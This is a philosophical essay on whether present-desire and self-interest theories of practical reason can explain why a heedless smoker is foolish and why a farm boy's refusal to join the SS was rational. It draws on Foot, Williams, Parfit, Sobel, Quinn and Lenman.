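People care about many things that are not on their minds. Fehige gives the example of a plumber who is mending a dripping tap and not thinking about his children. They are still dear to him, and he may be mending the tap to pay their college fees. Fehige therefore proposes that something is dear to a person if the thought of it would please her when she pictured it fully and vividly, whether or not she is thinking of it now. He suggests refinements to deal with drugs, daydreams and bad moods, such as asking how she would feel in a cool hour when she was sober and undisturbed.

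Many smokers are like the plumber. A man outside a pub who says he doesn't care about cancer may only mean that he isn't worrying about it tonight. If clearly imagining himself in a cancer ward would horrify him, he has a standing concern for his health, and his reason to stop smoking may come from that. The concern can also be general. Sharon Street holds that a person's reasons depend on her own evaluative attitudes, and Shemmer (2019) notes in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that Street appeals to desires as broad as the desire for future pleasure. Someone who has never thought about her lungs may well have a desire like that.

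But suppose Clare pictures the cancer ward in full and feels only a faint unease. By Fehige's test, her health is then only slightly dear to her. Her standing concern for her health does have a weight of 0.05, and her desire to smoke still outweighs it.

A desire theorist could try to give this weak concern more authority. Some philosophers think that a desire gives us reasons only if we identify with it, and many smokers regard their craving as an enemy. If Clare does, the craving's 10 no longer counts, and even a slight concern for her health is enough to make smoking foolish. Or she may have adopted a policy of refusing cigarettes, knowing that she decides badly when someone offers her one. Shemmer points out that such a policy protects her only while she doesn't reconsider it. He imagines someone who never drinks more than two glasses of wine with friends, until one evening the conversation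 turns to the merits of drinking policies. Once the drinker is thinking her policy through at leisure, a present-desire theorist can consider only what she wants now.

Shemmer proposes that some policies work like a constitution, which an ordinary law can't override and a simple majority can't amend. Certain desires would then not count as grounds for dropping the policy, even while the person was reconsidering it. He claims only that future reasons have this authority for some people some of the time, not that everyone has reason to adopt such a policy. He thinks this matches how people treat the future, and perhaps it does. But a smoker who identifies with his smoking and has never wanted a policy against it may still have no reason to stop.

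### Informed desires

Bernard Williams developed the best-known theory of this kind. He began with an agent's "subjective motivational set", which includes her desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to value things. On his view, she has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from this set could motivate her to do it. He called such reasons internal and doubted that there are any others.

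Sound deliberation corrects false beliefs. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. He has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he wants to. Besides finding means to her ends, a person who deliberates may work out how to fit her projects together or imagine what an outcome would be like, and she may gain or lose desires as a result. A smoker who visits a cancer ward and comes out determined to stop has deliberated in this broad sense.

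Williams considered a case very close to Foot's, in which a man needs medicine but insists that he has no interest in preserving his health. We may tell him that he has a reason to take it because we suspect that at some level he must want to be well. But Williams thought the man has no internal reason to take it if he really lacks this interest, has no false beliefs and could not acquire the interest by deliberating. Williams added that these are strong assumptions, which we seldom know to be true. That is a good reason to doubt that we have ever met such a man, but it doesn't explain why he would be foolish, if he would be.

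Williams linked reasons to motivation because he thought a reason must be able to explain what someone does. This requirement does not by itself favour Hume. Sobel (2007) observes in *Subjectivism and Blame* that followers of Kant typically accept it too. They think certain considerations would move anyone who deliberated in an ideally rational way, whatever she cared about at the start. If Clare's own future health were one of these, she would have an internal reason to stop smoking. Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, argued that Williams could not rule this out by appealing to his requirement. We have to know what sound deliberation includes before we can ask what would move someone who deliberates soundly.

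Parfit distinguished three versions of what he called the Present-aim Theory. On the instrumental version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires. On the deliberative version, they have most reason to do what they would want now if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. The critical version adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and that reason may require others, so a person has most reason to do what would best fulfil a set of desires that includes all the required ones and excludes the irrational ones.

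The instrumental version uses w as it is. The deliberative version replaces it with the weight Clare would give to the illness after thinking hard, which for most people would be greater. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who described a neglected future pain as "foreseen but not fore felt". An accurate impression of the pain would stop most people from neglecting it, but Sidgwick doubted that it would stop everyone, and Sobel grants the point. If Clare thinks as vividly as she can and w rises only from 0.05 to 0.08, the deliberative version still favours smoking.

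Parfit explains in *Rationality and Reasons* that, on the deliberative version, a fact is relevant if knowing it might affect our motivation. So if no fact about lung cancer could affect a smoker's motivation, those facts are not relevant for him, and he might, oddly, count as fully informed without ever having heard of the disease.

A defender of the critical version can agree with Foot about Clare by saying that reason requires her to give the illness a weight well above 0.1. Clare does not have that much concern and would not acquire it by deliberating, so her reason to stop comes from a standard that her desires fail to meet. This version is therefore not a present-desire theory in the sense Foot attacked, despite Parfit's name for it. Foot could accept it and then ask where the standard comes from.

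### Future Tuesdays and future agony

Parfit imagined a man with what he called Future-Tuesday-Indifference to show that a pattern of concern can be irrational. This man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those he will have on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds its pains as much as anyone would. He would therefore choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows how much the operation will hurt. If he is irrational, the fault must lie in what he cares about, and instrumentalists deny that such a fault is possible.

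Clare is not nearly as strange as the man who ignores Tuesdays. Most people care somewhat less about distant events, and distance in time is less arbitrary than the name of a day. Parfit treated whether it is irrational to care less about one's more distant future as a separate question. The man's case may show that some ends are open to criticism, but we need a further argument to criticise Clare's.

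Michael Smith thinks that an informed-desire theorist can criticise this man without abandoning the theory. On his account, treating Tuesdays differently is an arbitrary distinction that makes the man's desires less coherent and unified, and ideal deliberation would remove it. Parfit replied that we need to know which distinctions are arbitrary. According to Parfit, it is arbitrary to care less about an ordeal because it will happen on a Tuesday, but not because it will hurt less, since the amount of pain gives us a reason to care and the day of the week does not. Desire theorists can't give this explanation, because they deny that facts about pain give us reasons to care about it.

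Parfit's reply is strong, but even without it, Smith's proposal would not help with Clare. Her desires are about as unified as anyone's, since she treats all distant events alike and reduces her concern for each by the same percentage a year.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit gave a more direct argument, which he called the Agony Argument. Suppose I know that some future event will cause me agony, and that even after ideal deliberation I have no desire to avoid it. On theories that base reasons on present desires, I have no reason to avoid it. But I plainly do have a reason, so these theories are false. Someone might object that a sensation is not agony unless the person strongly wants it to stop. Parfit agreed that I will want it to stop while I am having it, but I might still have no desire now to avoid it.

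This argument resembles Foot's, but Parfit asks us to judge directly whether there is a reason, so he does not need her disputed inference that someone who acts foolishly is neglecting a reason. He also chose a case in which the reason is harder to deny because, as Sobel notes, many desire theorists are willing to accept that some people have no reason to be moral, but it would be harder to accept that some have no reason to avoid agony.

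In *Subjective Prohibitions*, Richard Chappell (2010) says he thinks the argument is more ambitious than it needs to be. He points out that it would count equally against nihilists, who believe there are no reasons at all, and suggests concentrating on what desire-based theories positively recommend. Clare's case shows why this might be effective. If w is 0.05, a present-desire theorist has to say that she ought to smoke, as well as deny that she has enough reason to stop.

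Street defended the desire theory against these examples in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". She thinks we find Parfit's man irrational because we haven't imagined him in enough detail. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, describes her two ways of filling in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, so that each Tuesday he bitterly regrets the operation he arranged. His earlier and later selves conflict, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. In the other, he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street calls this man Indy and compares his calm to that of a monk who can distance himself from the pain of hot coals. She thinks Indy seems less irrational once we picture him clearly.

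Chappell replies that Indy's calm changes the example. If Indy doesn't suffer on Tuesdays, it is sensible to schedule his operations then. Even without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. To test whether he is indifferent to suffering just because it falls on a Tuesday, we have to suppose that suffering feels the same to him every day. So Chappell offers Indy a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, produced by a machine that may also convince him that it is Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever.

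The reply seems right, and the smoker is even further from Indy than Parfit's man is. He is indifferent to cancer now but will mind it terribly when he has it, so he is more like the man whose selves are at war than like a monk who stays calm on hot coals. Street's defence might excuse a smoker who would be unconcerned about cancer even while dying of it, but Foot's argument does not depend on such a smoker.

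According to Shemmer, Street would say that the danger of cancer has no bearing on what this smoker should do if he cares about nothing it would affect. She explains our contrary intuition as a generalisation from ourselves. Nearly all of us want to avoid future agony, and we find it hard to imagine someone who doesn't. This may well be part of the explanation. But people also form many true beliefs by generalising from their own experience, and Street still needs a reason to think that this one is false. The smoker's future suffering also seems to be exactly what he is overlooking.

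### Desires she will have later

Clare will badly want healthy lungs at forty-five, and that future desire may seem to be the obvious source of her reason to stop smoking now. Nagel's example of a trip to Italy supports the idea. If I will be in Rome in six weeks and will have a reason to speak Italian then, I seem to have a reason to start learning it today. I will usually also have a present desire to manage well there, but Nagel thought my reason did not depend on it.

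Nagel's explanation was that reasons are timeless. If there is a reason for something to happen at a certain time, there is a reason beforehand to help bring it about. A person who recognised only "dated" reasons, which hold at one time and not at others, would have no reason to prepare for what she will need later, or even to regret having failed to prepare. Nagel thought that people who accept timeless reasons see the present as one of many equally real times in a single life. Someone who can't see why her future reasons should matter now is, in his word, dissociated from her future self.

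Nagel also argued that the present-desire theory implies that people have reasons they don't have. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* discusses his example of someone who now wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow, but knows that by then she will no longer want it and will have no other reason to eat it. On the present-desire theory, she still has a reason to buy one, and Nagel thought this was clearly irrational. A Humean could avoid this result by ignoring all present desires about the future, but he relies on those desires, including whatever concern Clare has for her lungs, to explain prudence. The paper replies that a Humean who understands his theory correctly can explain both prudent action and other action that aims at the future.

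A desire theorist who says that Clare's wish at forty-five gives her a reason at twenty-five has given up the present-desire theory and accepted Foot's point that some reasons do not depend on present desires. The theorist can still try to show that every reason comes from some desire, a claim Foot denied in her late work.

Sobel defends a theory of this kind. He relies on the principle that if someone will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to make it easier to get, which he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle. He thinks this is no more objectionable to a desire theorist than the principle that we should take the means to our ends. It doesn't imply that anything in particular is worth wanting. It only helps people get what they will want, so reason remains the slave of the passions, in Hume's phrase. If someone insists that a theory with this principle shouldn't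 be called subjectivist, Sobel advises subjectivists to accept the theory and give up the label.

Sobel adds that even on Parfit's view, the reason to avoid agony depends on an attitude. Parfit held that a painful state is bad only because we dislike the sensation, and that we have no reason to dislike it. So the Agony Argument, even if it succeeds, leaves open whether all our reasons come from what we happen to like and dislike at some time. Sobel is right about this, and Foot's argument about the smoker leaves the same question open.

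But if reasons can pass from one time to another, perhaps they can also pass from one person to another. Nagel thought so, and used the parallel with prudence to argue for altruism. Sobel replies that an agent lasts through time, so her later concerns are hers in a way that other people's are not. Shemmer objects that this doesn't settle when those later concerns should count. For example, my birthday in ten years is also mine, but I have no reason to celebrate it today.

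Sobel also asks how much weight a future reason should have in the present. If it keeps its full weight, w is 1 and nearly everyone is irrational, since hardly anyone gives the future as much weight as the present. If it loses some weight, it is hard to say how much. Sobel does not answer this, but Clare's case hardly requires an answer, because any weight over 0.1 makes smoking foolish.

Another of Shemmer's objections is more troubling. Suppose I learn that I will one day lose all my intellectual interests and devote myself to making money. I don't disapprove of such a life, but it doesn't appeal to me now. On Sobel's principle, I already have a reason to help this future self get rich, which is hard to believe. Sobel acknowledges that cases where a person's values change need more discussion. It is much easier to believe that I have a reason to spare my future self from agony. If future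 desires gave us reasons simply because we will have them, the two cases should seem more alike than they do. Perhaps I have a reason to prevent the agony because of how bad it is to be in that state, and not just because of what I will want when I am in it.

The theory must also specify which future desires count, because what Clare will want depends on what she does now. If she keeps smoking, she will lie in hospital longing to be well, but if she stops, the longing that was supposed to give her a reason to stop will never exist. The theory must therefore count desires she would have if she acted differently, but it can't count all of them. Suppose, to adapt an example of Parfit's, that a drug would give Clare a strong craving every morning, which she could always satisfy at once. It seems absurd that she has a reason to take the drug and satisfy the cravings.

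Eden Lin has worked on this problem for several years. In the abstract of a talk, *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, Lin (2017) argued that desire theorists could answer Parfit only by accepting an otherwise implausible view about which future desires count. Lin (2021) is more hopeful in *Philosopher Spotlight*, where he describes the published version of the paper. In that version, he finds that "futurist subjectivism", his name for the theory, has significant advantages over theories that count only present desires, and he proposes a solution to the problem. But in *Philosopher Spotlight* he also mentions an earlier article in which he argued that no desire-based theory of reasons can guarantee that everyone always has a reason to act prudently, even if a person's good consists in getting what she wants.

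The difficulty is worse when the harm is death. Suppose that smoking would not make Clare ill but would kill her in her sleep at forty-five. She would not live to wish she had stopped, and she would have no later desires for her death to frustrate. It would still seem foolish to give up half her life for a pleasure worth 10. To explain this, a futurist has to appeal to desires she would have had if she had lived, which are future desires only in a stretched sense. A simpler explanation is that she would lose many good years.

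### Rationality at a time

In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), Brian Hedden argues that what it is rational for someone to believe, prefer or do at a given time depends only on her state of mind at that time. On his view, her beliefs about what she wanted yesterday or will want tomorrow matter only in the way her beliefs about other people's attitudes do. He therefore denies that rationality requires us to keep the same ultimate preferences over time, or to defer to the preferences we expect to have later.

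Part of Hedden's case rests on puzzles about personal identity. Suppose each half of Clare's brain will go into a new body, and both resulting people will remember her life. Philosophers disagree about whether either of them will be Clare. It would be odd if she had to settle this before she could know what it was rational to do this afternoon. On Hedden's view she doesn't have to, because what is rational for her does not depend on which future people are her.

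If Hedden is right, Sobel can't explain Clare's folly by saying that the woman in hospital will be the same person. But it doesn't follow that the present-desire theory is true. Hedden claims that whether someone is rational depends only on facts about her mind at the time. One such fact is that Clare, at twenty-five, knows that smoking will cause terrible suffering and gives that suffering a weight of 0.05. A philosopher can accept everything Hedden says about time and still hold that Clare is irrational to care so little, as a defender of Parfit's critical version would. Foot's criticism of the smoker also concerned how he is now.

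Hedden's view may even help Foot with her larger aim. Sobel used the unity of a person's life to explain why her own future desires give her reasons and other people's do not. If the woman in hospital is like someone else for the purposes of rationality, a philosopher who thinks Clare has a reason to spare her must explain in some other way why Clare would have no reason to spare a stranger.

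## Whether a theory of rationality must answer to judgements of good action

Foot wanted to show that everyone has reason to be just, and the case of the smoker shows at most that everyone has reason to be prudent. She found more support in two papers by her friend Warren Quinn. "Putting Rationality in Its Place" argues that a desire, as Humeans usually conceive it, does not by itself give anyone a reason to do anything. "Rationality and the Human Good" argues that rationality could not matter as much as people think it does if it allowed shameful acts. Foot relied mainly on the argument about shameful acts, but the argument about desire also helps her, because people who assume that desires give reasons and doubt that justice does will think it is the just person who needs defending.

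### The man who turns on radios

Quinn imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees switched off. He doesn't do this to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that his actions are not mere reflexes. He will go into a room because he believes there is a radio inside, but not if he believes the radio is wired to explosives. The state therefore combines with his beliefs to produce action, as desires are supposed to do.

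Quinn could not see that this man has even a weak reason to turn on the radio in front of him, though it would cost him nothing. The state may help to explain why he does it, but it "does not make the act sensible". His argument has two premises:

1. If desires gave reasons simply because they dispose people to act, the radio man would have a reason to turn on radios.
2. He has no such reason.
3. So desires do not give reasons simply because they dispose people to act.

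Quinn's explanation was that acting on a disposition makes sense only if one thinks it "leads to something good" or away from something bad, and the radio man sees nothing good in turning on radios. Suppose he learns that his bedridden neighbour enjoys hearing music through the wall. His neighbour's pleasure now gives him a reason to turn on the radio, and he would have that reason even without the strange disposition.

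According to the review in the London Review of Books, someone who cites a desire as her reason may mean only that she has it, or that satisfying it would be good in some way. Merely having a desire does not seem to be enough to give her a reason, as the examples of the radio man and the urge to jump that vertigo can produce at the top of a tall building show. But if she means that satisfying the desire would be good, she is appealing to a value. The reviewer concludes too quickly that the desire theory is only a special case of the theory that values give reasons. A Humean can reply that getting something is good for a person only because she wants it. But the Humean would then have to say that turning on radios is good for the radio man, which is no easier to believe than that he has a reason to do it.

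Philosophers who agree with Quinn about the radio man disagree about what the man lacks. Michael Smith thinks the problem is that he would not like the result. Smithies and Weiss think the problem is that he does not feel attracted to turning radios on. They point out that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food, though it may have no beliefs about what is good. They also cite Huckleberry Finn, who feels sympathy for Jim, a runaway slave, and has a good reason to help him escape, even though Huck believes it is morally required to turn Jim in.

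Donald Davidson described a man with a yen to drink a can of paint. Smithies and Weiss hold, surprisingly, that the yen gives him some reason to drink it, though the danger of being sick easily outweighs that reason. Jonathan Dancy, whom they quote, thinks that wanting to do something silly does not make it any less silly. Dancy's view seems better if a reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act. But Smithies and Weiss are discussing what it makes sense for someone to do given the information he has, and a strong attraction to something may be evidence that it is worth having. Huck's case also looks different if reasons are facts. The fact that Jim will otherwise go back to slavery counts in favour of helping him, and Huck's sympathy lets Huck respond to that fact even though his beliefs about morality are mistaken.

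Foot does not have to settle this dispute, because her case against the present-desire theory requires only that being disposed to do something is not in itself a reason to do it.

### Whether the radio man wants anything

A Humean may object that the radio man does not really want to turn on radios, so his case shows nothing about desire. Quinn said he was "not at all sure" whether the man's state was a desire. Smithies and Weiss argue that it is not. A basic desire is one that does not rest on any further reason, and they hold that a state counts as one partly because it gives its owner reasons. They conclude that a basic desire must be a feeling of attraction or aversion, or a disposition to have such a feeling.

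The Humean can reasonably dismiss the radio man by saying that a desire also requires a feeling, but he then loses one of his best arguments. Smith had argued that anyone with a goal must have a desire, since a desire is a disposition to make the world fit the goal. The radio man has a desire in that sense. If a desire also requires a feeling, Smith's argument no longer shows that everyone who acts for a reason has a desire, because someone might be moved to act without the feeling, as the radio man is. A present-desire theorist who relies on the argument from motivation needs one kind of desire that both accompanies every intentional action and gives reasons. Smith's dispositions accompany every intentional action but do not seem to give reasons, while desires that include a feeling may give reasons but need not accompany every action.

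Smithies and Weiss deny that all reasons come from desires, so they do not defend the present-desire theory. They allow that someone who sees a stranger suffering and feels nothing may still have a reason to help, because she has reason to believe that relieving suffering is worthwhile.

Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, defends the Humean in another way. He thinks Quinn went wrong by putting a single desire "under the philosophical microscope". A creature that only ever wanted to keep eating plankton would probably never form the idea of a reason. Human beings have many desires, which fit together in stable patterns, and Lenman thinks reasons emerge from those patterns. He describes a man who turns on the radio because the music will give him pleasure. The man wants to do things that lead to pleasure later, fears that he will regret a joyless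 life, and knows that people tend not to like joyless company. His action makes perfect sense, and Lenman has explained it entirely by what he wants.

Lenman makes a similar point about Elizabeth Anscombe's example of someone who wants a saucer of mud. Anscombe held that we can't understand such a want unless the person sees something desirable in having the mud. Lenman replies that we understand perfectly well what it would be to want to be handed a saucer of mud, which is why the wish seems so odd. He accepts that people usually want things for their desirable features, but he thinks these features count as desirable because people have stable habits of wanting and liking them, not the other way round.

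Lenman is right that the radio case does not refute every theory that traces reasons to desires. But in making the man's action intelligible, he added pleasure, an escape from regret and other people's affection, all of which most of us think good. His example therefore doesn't show whether the man's reason comes from the pattern of his desires or from these goods. We could test this by giving Quinn's radio man a larger pattern of desires without adding anything good. Suppose he plans his walks to pass electrical shops, saves money to buy radios he can turn on, and avoids doctors who might cure him, but enjoys none of it. His dispositions are now stable and well organised, but he seems to have no more reason to turn on radios than before, and we might feel sorrier for him. Lenman could say that this pattern is still too narrow or too unlike ours. He would then have to say which patterns give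 reasons, which would be hard without mentioning what is worth wanting.

Lenman also thinks that Foot's remarks about smoking amount to little more than "insistence". She wrote that we need no special explanation of why people look after their future, only of why some do not. Lenman replies that we would also look for an explanation if a man of twenty-five had never shown any interest in sex, and that sexual interest is a matter of desire, not of recognising reasons. This is a fair criticism of Foot's remark, since a lack of concern may need explaining only because it is rare. But Foot's argument started from the judgement that the smoker is foolish. Few people would say the same of the man with no interest in sex, so Lenman's comparison does not explain that judgement.

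### Rationality as the master virtue

Quinn's other argument, in *Rationality and the Human Good* (1992), concerns what rationality is for. He distinguishes reason, a faculty, from rationality, the excellence of that faculty. He calls a theory of rationality neo-Humean if practical reason, on that theory, aims at the greatest satisfaction of the agent's desires and preferences, once corrected for such things as misinformation and wishful thinking. On such a theory, nobody's basic desires are irrational in themselves, although they may be impossible to satisfy together.

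The argument is a reduction to absurdity. Cázares Blanco (2016), in *Las concepciones neo-humeanas de la racionalidad práctica*, reconstructs it in seven steps, which we can shorten to this:

1. On a neo-Humean theory, rationality is an excellence in finding ways to satisfy the agent's desires, however shameful the ends or the means.
2. Rationality is a quality of character, as courage is.
3. A quality of character that guides people's actions but is indifferent to whether they are shameful is itself shameful.
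4. So neo-Humean rationality is a shameful quality.
5. But rationality is supposed to be the excellence with the most authority over what a person should do, and a shameful quality could not be that.
6. So neo-Humean theories are false.

Quinn supports the third premise by comparing rationality with an adviser. In Cázares Blanco's version of the example, Pedro envies a colleague and wants to ruin his reputation. If I see this and suggest the most effective way to do it, I share in Pedro's vileness, even if I have nothing against the colleague. I am also to blame if Pedro's aim is good, such as paying for important research, and I advise him to get the money by faking experimental results. Neo-Humean rationality would give the same advice in both cases. Quinn admits that this defect will never show in someone who has no shameful desires, but he thinks it is still there.

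Cázares Blanco objects that indifference to an end is a fault only in something that could influence the end. Suppose Pedro is now a businessman who has stolen the formula for a drug, and he uses an excellent computer program to work out how to market it. The program's excellence is not shameful, because the program cannot question what Pedro is doing. Neo-Humeans think that reason is like the program, in that it identifies means to ends that our desires supply. Cázares Blanco adds that when neo-Humeans call rationality good, they mean only that it is good for finding means, and they can say without contradiction that a good instrument can serve a bad purpose.

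This is a strong objection to the third premise. An adviser is a person who could have refused to help, which need not be true of a skill. A poisoner's knowledge of chemistry is not wicked, although the poisoner is. So Quinn probably fails to show that neo-Humean rationality is itself shameful.

But he does not need to show this if rationality has the authority that the fifth premise gives it. Pedro can use the computer program to work out how to sell the drug, but he still has to decide whether to sell it. If rationality is like the program, it cannot settle that question either. Calling the sale rational would then mean only that it would get Pedro what he wants, which an honest person could accept without feeling any pressure to imitate him. The claim that justice is sometimes irrational worries people because they think rationality determines what they should do in the end.

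Cázares Blanco accepts this consequence. She denies that a true Humean gives rationality any such authority, since Hume thought that reason by itself moves nobody. On her account, reason supplies information but does not choose or recommend means. A person's desires determine what he does with the information, so he may reject the most effective means because it offends his moral feelings. Quinn had recognised that Hume held a view of this kind, and in a note he calls him the "maverick" who thought that actions could be reasonable only in a loose manner of speaking. Quinn's targets were modern writers such as David Gauthier, who present their theories of rational choice as guides to what a person should do. Cázares Blanco's defence protects Hume by giving up the claim that Quinn attacked.

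Her inert conception of reason also seems too weak. A woman might want above all to get well, know that the tablets beside her bed will cure her, and have no objection to taking them, yet leave them where they are. She would have all the information that reason could supply, but most instrumentalists would still call her irrational, because they think rationality includes taking the means to one's ends as well as knowing them. Kieran Setiya, who also rejects Quinn's claim about authority, built a revised version of the argument on this fuller idea of efficiency. He concluded, in words quoted in the blog post *Efficiency as a Vice*, that general efficiency is "at least a defect of character", which a fully virtuous person would not have. Cázares Blanco thinks Setiya was wrong to treat instrumental rationality as a disposition that moves people. The tablets example suggests that Setiya was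 right to do so, whether or not the rest of his argument works.

### The farm boy from the Sudetenland

Foot presented Quinn's idea in *Natural Goodness* and returned to it in *Rationality and Goodness*, her last published paper. The paper begins with a letter from the collection *Dying We Live*. On 3 February 1944 a young man, whom the book identifies only as a farm boy from the Sudetenland, wrote to tell his parents that he and a friend had been sentenced to death for refusing to join the SS. He wrote that they would "rather die than stain our consciences with such deeds of horror". Foot asks whether he made a rational choice, and on what theory of rationality anyone could show that he did.

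Foot thinks the self-interest theory cannot show that the farm boy who refused to join the SS acted rationally. Its defenders can say that a man who joined might suffer terrible remorse or lose the capacity for some innocent pleasures. Foot agrees that these are real costs, but she suspects special pleading when philosophers assume that they must always outweigh what he gains. They were not large for Gustav Wagner, the deputy commander of a Nazi death camp, whom Foot had discussed in an earlier paper. Quinn reports that when the authorities caught Wagner at sixty-eight, he said that he had "thoroughly enjoyed Brazil" and had not thought about the past. The farm boy lost his whole adult life, and it would be rash to assume that remorse would have made that life worse for him than no life at all.

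Foot is less convincing about the present-desire theory. She says that its defenders could call the boy's choice rational only by counting whatever people choose as rational, or by pretending that he no longer feared hanging or wanted to live. But they could instead say that he wanted very much to live and wanted even more not to take part in atrocities. His letter suggests this, and he could have had both desires before he had to choose. If so, the theory implies that he was right to refuse.

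The theory does much worse with someone who lacks the boy's scruples. Suppose another boy receives the same order. He knows what the SS does and does not mind, and he would like the uniform and the pay. The present-desire theorist has to say that he has no reason to refuse, and that he would be acting against reason if he chose to hang. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Foot as trying to show that refusing would be a rational choice for any human being in the same situation. If so, the horror of what the SS does must be a reason for both boys to refuse, even though the second boy does not care about it.

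### Reversing the order of proof

In "Moral Beliefs" Foot had started from a view about what gives people reasons and tried to show that just action satisfied it. Following Quinn, she now argued in the opposite direction:

1. The farm boy acted well, and it would have been shameful to join the SS.
2. If a theory of rationality implies that a good action like his was irrational, or that it is rational to do what is shameful, the theory is defective.
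3. The self-interest theory and the present-desire theory both have implications of this kind.
4. So both theories are defective.

She summed this up for Voorhoeve by saying that rationality "must pass the test of morality". She also thought the argument applied more widely than Quinn had claimed. He had used it only against instrumentalist theories, but if a conflict with moral judgement can discredit one theory of rationality, it can discredit others. *The Standards of Practical Reasoning* (Silverstein 2010) describes a rival approach, ethical rationalism, on which practical reasoning has standards of its own that we can understand without first knowing what good character is. Foot would reject the results of any such theory that allowed people to join the SS, however carefully they had been worked out.

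Foot's argument is more modest than the victory by decree it may seem to be, because she addresses it to someone she calls the moral doubter. The doubter is sure that the boy acted well, and may be deeply attached to morality, but worries that the boy had no reason to act as he did when there was so much against it. Foot answers that this worry comes from a theory of reasons, not from anything in the case. If the theory has no better support than the judgement it threatens, the doubter can stop worrying. Foot explicitly sets aside here the challenge of Thrasymachus, who denies that justice is a virtue.

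Foot also appeals to language, less successfully. The farm boy was in effect telling himself that he shouldn't have anything to do with the SS, and she says that words like "shouldn't" refer to reasons. She considers the reply that we sometimes use "should" only to report what certain rules require, but answers that moral words are "obviously not to be explained like that". In 1972 she had not found this obvious, and had challenged her opponents to explain how the moral "should" differed from the club secretary's. If Foot had an explanation by 2004, it came from Quinn's question about why rationality matters, and the point about language adds little.

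Some of Foot's opponents can accept the reversal. Lenman, who defends the expressivism she spent much of her life attacking, calls this part of her later work impressive. He agrees that we have no privileged idea of rationality, such as one based on self-interest, prior to our moral standards. But he calls this perhaps only "a rather modest retreat" from her view of 1972. When we say that the second boy has a reason to refuse, we may be relying on moral commitments of our own that we could have lacked. Foot wanted to show that this boy is making a mistake whatever commitments anyone has. The reversal does not establish that, and she looked to her account of human needs to do so.

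### Several kinds of reasons

Foot did not replace desire or self-interest with another single source of reasons. Philosophy Experiments quotes her as saying that practical rationality is "taking the right things as reasons". These include justice and charity, the agent's own interests and the satisfaction of her desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she added family and friendship as further sources that can't be reduced to the others. A woman who sits up all night with a sick friend may be doing more than charity requires and may expect nothing in return, but the fact that he is her friend is reason enough to do it.

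None of these considerations always takes priority. Foot thought the common claim that moral considerations are overriding was an "edifying sounding pronouncement" that rested on a confusion. A captured soldier may lie to save himself. Someone may break a trivial promise when she unexpectedly gets the chance to do something she has longed to do for years.

The example of the trivial promise treats the satisfaction of a desire as a reason, but it is compatible with Quinn's argument about the radios if a desire of the right kind can give a reason. A woman who has always longed to see the Northern Lights sees something wonderful in them, and she will be delighted if she goes and disappointed if she doesn't. The radio man has nothing like this. Foot can say that longings count because of what people see in the things they long for and how it feels to have those longings satisfied or frustrated.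 But she can't then treat desire as a source of reasons independent of what is good.

More seriously, she gives no method for weighing these reasons against each other. The soldier may lie to save his life, but the farm boy may not join the SS to save his. The cases differ in relevant ways, since the lie may hurt nobody who has a right to the truth, while the SS murders people. But Foot's theory does not specify how much these differences count. We have to judge the case first and then say that the stronger reasons were on the side we chose. The present-desire theory gave a definite answer about Clare once we knew how much she cared about her illness. Foot would say that a definite answer is no advantage if it is wrong, and that sensible people weigh such things every day without a formula. That seems true, but then her account of reasons can't settle a case on which sensible people disagree.

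### From foolish acts to shameful ones

If we keep the judgement that the smoker is foolish and adjust our theory of reasons to fit it, we still have a weaker case for doing the same with the judgement that it would be shameful to join the SS. Almost everyone agrees that joining would be shameful, but many people who are certain of this would call the second boy, who joins without a qualm, evil rather than say that he is acting against reason.

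The word "shameful" raises the same problem as "foolish". If a shameful act is a morally disgraceful one, everyone can agree that joining the SS is shameful, but a Humean will deny that a theory is defective for allowing disgraceful acts to be rational. If a shameful act is one that the person has most reason not to do, no acceptable theory could call it rational, but the Humean will then deny that it would be shameful for the second boy to join. Foot needs the first sense to get agreement about the case and the second to refute the theory. For "foolish", she could at least appeal to how people talk, but people disagree much more about whether someone who acts wickedly must be neglecting a reason.

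Foot wanted to say that the farm boy did not act against reason when he refused, and that the second boy does act against reason when he joins. Far more people accept the first judgement, including many who think that rationality and morality can conflict. It is enough to refute a self-interest theory on which the farm boy had most reason to save his life, but it is consistent with the present-desire theory. To refute that theory, Foot needs the judgement about the second boy, which is the one people dispute.

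Quinn's question about the importance of rationality is meant to fill the gap. The point does not depend on calling rationality a master virtue, which not everyone will do. If practical rationality is responding well in action to the reasons one has, then a fully rational person does what the reasons favour on balance, and there is no further standard by which she ought to have done something else. A Humean who accepts this can still answer that the second boy has most reason to join, and that this is a sad fact about reasons, not an absurdity. Quinn does not prove him wrong, but he does show how much the Humean is claiming, because the Humean can't add that the boy should still refuse in some more important sense.

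Voorhoeve suggested instead that it matters to a person to be rational in the limited sense of consistently pursuing what she cares about, because those ends are hers. Foot asked which of her desires he meant, and whether they included what she will want in twenty years but does not want now. Voorhoeve said that even those desires have some connection with the person's own projects, present or future, whereas goodness may have none. This does distinguish the smoker, who will have to live with his damaged lungs, from the second boy, whose actions will make other people suffer.

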